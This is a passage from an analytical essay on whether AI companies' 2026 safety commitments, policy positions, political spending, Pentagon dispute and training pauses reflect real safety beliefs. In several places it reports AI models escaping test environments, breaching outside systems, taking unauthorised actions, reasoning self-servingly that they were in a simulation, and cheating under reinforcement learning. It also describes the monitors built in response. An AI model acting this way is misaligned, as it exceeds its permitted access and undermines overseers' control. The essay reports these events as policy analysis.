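On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin, the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Later limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. OpenAI argued that cautious companies would fall behind without shared rules. By then another of its agents had escaped from a test environment, and OpenAI had paused some of its work.

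The November proposal went well beyond the July endorsement because OpenAI now asked for limits, while the staff statement had asked only for the means to impose them. But OpenAI named no one to check that companies obeyed. In the game, leaders with *v* below 6 would sign an agreement without such checks and then have a reason to break it. The proposal could still lead to a real rule, which would require OpenAI to accept an outside judge of its own models, but until then OpenAI has given up very little by making it.

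OpenAI asked for weaker regulation as competitive and political pressure against regulation grew, then for stronger regulation after its own models got out of control. We would expect the later changes from people who respond to evidence of danger, but the weaker requests of 2025 are harder to explain that way.

### Safety promises that depended on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety frameworks, which are unilateral commitments about what each company will do before it trains or releases a dangerous model. Both have allowed themselves to weaken those commitments if competitors are less careful.

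OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

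Anthropic already had a similar exception in its October 2024 policy. The company said it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It would also acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its safeguards might protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones.

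These exceptions make sense for any leader with *v* below 8. But they let the least careful company lower everyone's standards. Suppose three companies each promise to be slightly more careful than their least careful rival. If that rival drops a safeguard, all three can weaken theirs and still keep their promises.

In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to pause. Its original policy had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer). The policy tied specific safeguards to levels of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a way to keep risk at an acceptable level.

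Anthropic explained the revision publicly. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", and a board member objected to "tying [ourselves] to the mast" (Semafor). In a statement to Business Insider, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation (Firstpost). It presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026).

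The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) begins with recommendations for the whole industry. It adds a safety roadmap, published risk reports and rules for outside review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. The policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks all companies should do. This fits the game well, because a leader with *v* between 1 and 6 would refuse to slow down alone but recommend that all companies slow down together.

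Critics replied that a promise to pause matters only when keeping it hurts the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every company's safety promises worthless. He summarises their worry by asking, "If Anthropic can’t make the commitment, why should anyone else?"

The critics are right that Anthropic benefited from the promise. It made the promise in 2023, when competition was already fierce, and used its reputation for caution to attract researchers and customers. It kept those benefits when it withdrew the promise. But a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little for safety if OpenAI, Google and xAI had kept going, so its leaders may have withdrawn the promise while still worrying about safety. The withdrawal does show that there were consequences they would not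 accept for the sake of slowing down.

The change also made Anthropic's policy positions more important. If a company gives up restraining itself because only a rule for everyone would work, it should ask for that rule. Amodei did so on 10 June, when he called for a federal law that would require tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would let the government stop a model that failed (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)).

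OpenAI's framework may now become stricter, since the expensive breach gave the company a commercial reason to tighten safeguards that commercial pressure had helped to loosen. In August, after the breach, OpenAI said it would revise the framework with help from outside organisations. Altman warned that better monitoring could require extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models used (TechSpot).

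### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill was much weaker than its June framework. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the text was last edited on 29 September, the day Amodei signed the White House accord.

The draft uses a threshold of 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 1047's, together with a $500 million revenue test. A court could halt a model for 45 days at the Commerce Department's request. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other federal agency or official could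 suspend a model.

Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. But Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that because evaluators could certify themselves, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

#### The dispute over preemption

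The draft would have overridden state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI, including SB 53, but left laws on child safety and civil rights alone. The FRONTIER Act, as it stood in October, would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, and Hashim accepts that the two bills were mostly alike in this respect.

However, he notes an important difference in Anthropic's wording, which would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argued that this probably made it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. He also noted that the draft required the court to weigh the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it in use.

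The combination with fixed federal rules was also a problem, because the Commerce Department could not set standards and only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive the following year. Someone who expects AI to change that fast has good reason to want a regulator that can change its rules quickly.

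Self-interest explains the preemption clause well. After the summer's incidents, several states were preparing stricter laws, so Anthropic had more to gain in October than in June from a federal law that overrode them. The Carnegie Endowment observes that industries have historically been most willing to accept a federal rule at about this stage, when state laws have started to multiply but are not yet entrenched.

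The requirement for a court order may instead have come from distrust of the government. Two days after Amodei published his June essay, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users from its newest models, for reasons the company disputed. An executive who still feared AI could have concluded that the government, if given the power to block models, might use it against companies it disliked. That would explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to review the department's decisions, but not why the judge should also owe no deference to the independent evaluators, or why evaluators needed no licence.

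Within days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the preemption wording. Six weeks later, Amodei took a much stronger position. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. Amodei also wrote that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes.

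Amodei's position on lawsuits could be expensive for Anthropic, which already faces large legal claims. Liability was the core of the company's proposal on SB 1047 but was missing from its requests when it endorsed SB 53, so Amodei was returning to an old request. He also writes in his essay that a federal law should include risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a way to control the pace of frontier development (Amodei).

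The change came after public criticism, so Anthropic may have been repairing its reputation. Even so, critics could influence the company because it had a reputation for safety. The same draft from Meta would have surprised few people, and Meta would have had less reason to withdraw it. A revised bill that matched Amodei's essay would be better evidence of Anthropic's position than the essay itself.

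### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and their leaders also spent money to promote their positions. Much of it went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry group was Leading the Future, which supported candidates who favoured lighter regulation. Its early donors included Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz (Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026)). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, attributes $25 million to Brockman and $50 million to Andreessen and Horowitz together. Brockman donated his own money, not OpenAI's, but Fortune (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is also considered a force behind the group.

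Meta funded its own committees. According to the tracker, one called American Tech Excellence had $45 million and another for California had $20 million, though neither was active when the figures were compiled. Two others had worked on state races in Texas and Illinois.

Public First Action, which is tied to several super PACs, was on the other side and received $20 million from Anthropic in February. Leading the Future was then planning to spend $125 million over the year (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026)).

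| Group | Money from AI companies or their leaders | Election spending | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million from Brockman | $37.6 million | Lighter regulation, with one national framework |
| Meta's committees | At least $65 million from Meta | $1.9 million by about mid-2026 | State candidates friendly to the industry |
| Public First | $20 million from Anthropic | $23.3 million | Candidates who favour safety rules |

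The spending totals for Leading the Future and Public First come from Citation Needed, a project that tracks political money. The figures for Leading the Future's network run at least to mid-October, when one of its committees began advertising. Both totals cover reported spending for or against particular candidates but leave out much of what the nonprofits on both sides spent on general campaigning, so the real totals through the November elections were higher.

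The two sides' spending was closer than Leading the Future's plans had suggested. By late June safety groups, including some outside the Public First network, had spent nearly $28 million, and the industry's side had spent $22 million (Fortune (2026)). Public First Action said by the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)), so Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of its money. Leading the Future had $31.5 million left for the autumn after moving $20 million to affiliated groups (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)).

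Neither side's spending had achieved much by the summer. Fortune looked at 35 elections and concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return.

Anthropic's gift is modest evidence that its safety beliefs are sincere. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would not have funded supporters of regulation, and the gift set Anthropic against an administration that opposed state AI laws. But the sum was less than four hours' revenue at the rate of sales Anthropic had reached by June, and it brought the company a good deal of favourable publicity.

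Brockman's donations are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's requests. In June OpenAI praised New York's RAISE Act as part of a consensus that Congress should adopt. The super PAC Leading the Future had campaigned against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the act, when he ran for Congress. Calvin thought OpenAI's April policy proposals were a real improvement on its earlier ones, but cited the super PAC as a reason for doubt. Brockman could consistently want both a single national law and limits on superintelligence, but if he wanted legislators who would pass such limits, Bores was the kind of candidate to support.

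Anthropic has also taken positions that are hard to reconcile. It explained its February gift to Public First Action by saying that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards", according to an NPR story carried by WYSU (2026). Eight months later, Anthropic's own draft bill would have frozen much of that progress, and many of its allies thought the bill's federal safeguards were inadequate.

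## Where companies accepted a cost

In his November essay, Amodei claims that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is true of only some decisions, and that Anthropic sometimes had little choice. Two sets of events in 2026 allow a closer look: Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's contract terms, and the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic. An act is a costly signal only if the company expected to lose by it, so what its leaders knew at the time matters more than the outcome.

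### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyse foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

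In the autumn of 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

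Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other federal agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted.

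The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Anthropic replied that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day and amended it within days to restrict surveillance of Americans. Before the amendment, Amodei had told his staff that OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to The Information.

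#### The litigation

Congress created the supply chain designation to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. The Pentagon applied it to Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public. The record undermined their claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here."

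On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which relied on a 2018 law on procurement security, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude posed a national security risk covered by the law (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

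The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects it to agree, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

#### What Anthropic expected to lose

The contract was worth at most about $100 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's sales, which were running at roughly $14 billion a year in February. A company that cared only about profit might well have given up the contract for the publicity.

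But Hegseth had threatened more than the loss of the contract. Anthropic later told the San Francisco court that the full ban would cost it 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred corporate customers had contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year had already switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

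Anthropic had reason to emphasize the damage in court and play it down to customers. *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 5 March, assured customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected. Anthropic's account in court and this assurance could both be accurate, because Hegseth's announcement covered all business with military contractors, while the formal letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts.

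The government's lawyers later narrowed the designation further by accepting that contractors could use Claude for other work, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and described the harm to Anthropic as "a relatively contained risk" (MeriTalk).

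All of this happened after Amodei refused. At the time, he had heard only the broad threat, though he could also have expected the courts to block some of it. Suppose, using two invented figures, that "multiple billions" meant $3 billion and that he saw a 30% chance of the full ban taking effect and surviving in court. The expected loss would then be $900 million from the ban and about $100 million from the contract, together about 7% of a year's sales at February's rate.

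#### What it gained

Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US App Store on 28 February (Lightsource). Employees of Google and OpenAI had just published "We Will Not Be Divided" in support of Anthropic's position, so the company also gained admirers among the people it would most like to hire. Nobody has published how many of them joined Anthropic.

The company's annualised revenue then rose to $47 billion by the start of June, more than three times February's figure, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. But much of the growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool that was already selling fast, so the dispute can't have caused most of it. Sales might also have grown even faster without the dispute, so the growth doesn't show that it cost the company nothing.

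Amodei could have foreseen some good publicity, but probably not enough to make up for the expected loss. To bring in $1 billion from $20-a-month subscriptions, Anthropic would have needed more than four million new subscribers to stay for a year, and it would also have had to pay for the computing power they used. Its corporate customers, who provide more of its income, were at first more frightened than impressed.

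In October, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could still cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Prospectuses tend to list every conceivable risk, but this risk had already partly come true.

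The timing of the refusal also suggests that Anthropic wanted more than publicity. The Pentagon accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, but Amodei had been defending the two limits in private emails since December, before the press took an interest. Anthropic could not have enforced the limits, since they existed only in the contract and it could not see how the military used Claude. An executive who didn't care about them could have deleted two sentences and kept the contract, with almost no change in practice. Hegseth told Amodei that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted broader terms.

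The refusal is therefore the strongest evidence in any AI company's record that its leaders will risk a lot of money for a belief. In the invented example used earlier to explain Bayes's rule, giving up a contract had a likelihood ratio of 10 when it brought no benefit and 2 when it won other customers. The ratio for the real refusal is probably between the two, and closer to 10.

#### A different belief

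The belief Anthropic defended was mainly about what governments should be allowed to do with AI. A person can fear government uses of AI such as mass surveillance without fearing that AI will escape human control, and the reverse is also possible. Amodei connects the two fears, and in his January essay he called for "bright red lines" against totalitarianism made possible by AI. The limit on weapons is somewhat closer to a fear of losing control, since he defended it partly on the grounds that Claude was unreliable.

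In February, the same month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training. The promise was meant to guard against dangerous AI, and Anthropic dropped it because its rivals had not accepted a similar restraint. Yet it kept its limits on government use even though its rivals had accepted the Pentagon's terms. The refusal therefore can't show how much Anthropic would give up to prevent a catastrophe that no government intended. The training pauses are more relevant to that question.

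### The training pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their training twice in 2026.

| Company | When | What stopped | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | Some training | Its models breached Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Training of unreleased models | Two incidents reported in late July |
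| Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

In one of Anthropic's summer incidents, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by a British government institute. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic said the model showed "motivated reasoning" when it kept assuming it was in a simulation after finding evidence that it was on the real internet. Both companies partly blamed reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that can reward a model for cheating.

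The companies then built tools to catch such behaviour. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert its staff within 30 minutes and to pause the model automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time. Anthropic's monitoring blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a human.

The three pauses that followed incidents are weak evidence of safety beliefs. A company indifferent to catastrophe would also stop using a process that had just damaged other people's computers, if only for legal reasons. The summer pauses also put each company at less of a disadvantage because its closest rival stopped too. But neither company could be sure that Google, Meta or xAI would wait, and by early September none of those three had disclosed a pause.

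Some people in the industry thought the staff statement on pacing had led to the summer pauses. One commentator, widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, said the pauses might be a success for the statement but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time. Amodei used the same word in November to describe Anthropic's new delay.

#### What six weeks cost

Amodei called a six-week pause "very substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than 6 to 12 months (quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)). If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI, for example, the pause would use up about half of its lead. He also said the pause would last longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

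The AI Futures Project instead estimated how much the delay postpones dangerous capabilities, and its figure is much smaller. Lifland reports a median of only two to three days in the group's model, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so the company can use the time to improve the methods it will apply in January.

Both could be right. Releasing a product six weeks late can cost the company a good deal, even if the most dangerous systems arrive only days later than they would have. The cost test depends on the company's loss, but anyone who wants more time to make AI safe should care about how long those systems are delayed.

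Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by 10% (an invented figure), receiving it six weeks late would cost the company roughly $800 million in sales.

The true cost could be well below that. Customer demand had already strained Anthropic's supply of computing power by June, so the company could perhaps sell some of the capacity it was not using for pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose the delay if it were a cover for racing ahead.

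Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, at $106.45 (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). That added roughly $250 billion to the company's value and about $3.5 billion to each founder's holding. The founders' voting control meant they did not need investors' approval. Other news may have contributed to the rise, but the delay does not appear to have made Anthropic's owners poorer.

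#### The smaller promises

Amodei announced three other measures that may restrain Anthropic more than the delay does. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the first as a 14-day wait before the company uses any model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. AI now does much of the work of improving AI, so each wait would slow that work.

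Lifland estimates that keeping the wait in place the whole time AI is taking over AI research would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. That is several times the effect of the six-week delay. But Anthropic calls the wait an experiment and can end it at any time.

The second measure moves more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to about 150 product engineers Anthropic began moving to security in April. The new group is only about 2% of the company, by LinkedIn's count of its staff.

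The third measure, a pause in launching new models, costs a company more directly than a delay in training because a finished model earns nothing until customers can use it. Anthropic had already accepted a limited release in April, when it first offered its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic also benefited from that restraint. According to news reports cited in the San Francisco court's order, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos within weeks, although the Pentagon still called Anthropic a security risk.

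### Explanations from self-interest

**Liability** explains the pauses after incidents very well. OpenAI and Anthropic faced possible lawsuits, and they would have looked reckless if a second breach had happened while training continued unchanged. Anthropic's prospectus warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, so the company could have to pay for the damage itself. Liability explains Amodei's November essay less well, because a company trying to limit its exposure to lawsuits would not usually write that obeying AI law should not protect it from them.

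Security is a commercial reason for part of the six-week delay, since a model's weights are among Anthropic's most valuable property. But better protection against theft does not require waiting 14 days before using a finished model for research, or moving staff from building models to alignment.

The threat of regulation was growing by November. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were building. A company might slow down a little to persuade Congress that new restrictions are unnecessary.

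That would be an odd strategy for a company that was also asking Congress to act. Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the one Anthropic had adopted, but when Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the law mostly required what the company already did. Anthropic may have expected a law anyway and wanted to influence its terms, but that doesn't explain why it would ask for a longer wait than it was willing to impose on itself.

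Both companies were preparing to go public, which could explain the summer's announcements. Nolan describes them as competing to appear more attentive to safety without losing customers to each other. The share sale explains Anthropic's November delay less well, because the company announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had already raised the money.

The prospectus also fits this explanation poorly, because if Anthropic had thought that restraint would attract investors, it should have advertised it there. Mowshowitz found that the document instead played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety, and presented pacing as something the whole industry would have to do together. Perhaps Anthropic held back the news of the delay because it feared that investors would dislike it. If so, its leaders expected the delay to cost them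 something, which would make it better evidence of their safety beliefs, however the shares performed afterwards.

A critic could still combine these explanations, explaining the summer by liability, the delay by security and the essay by reputation. Together they would cover nearly everything, but only because the critic picked a new interest for each act after seeing it. The 14-day wait is the hardest to explain this way, because it slows the research that Anthropic's business plan depends on and few customers will ever notice it.

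### Whether policy positions changed as well

Anthropic kept asking for regulation after its dispute with the Pentagon began. In his February memo to staff, Amodei wrote that the department disliked Anthropic partly for supporting AI regulation. If he was right, the company could have improved its relations with the government by dropping the subject. In June he instead asked Congress to let the government block dangerous models.

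The dispute may also help explain why Anthropic's October draft bill would have required officials to persuade a judge before they could stop a model. In November Amodei again wanted the government itself to be able to block models, but under "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Lifland). His view of the danger stayed the same, but he changed his mind about who should act on it, which is classed as a secondary belief in the advocacy coalition framework. The change is understandable, since the government had just punished his company.

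OpenAI changed its conduct and policy together after the Hugging Face breach. Its pauses in work make its requests for shared limits somewhat more believable because they show that it is willing to stop, though so far it has done so only after something went wrong.

When Anthropic disclosed its summer pause, it wrote that the industry should adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible". Its draft bill, written within weeks of that statement, contained no such mechanism. The November announcements were more consistent, because Amodei asked lawmakers for a longer version of the wait Anthropic was starting to try itself. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, had told Nolan in September that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". The 14-day wait is at least predictable,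 and the outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check whether the company follows it.
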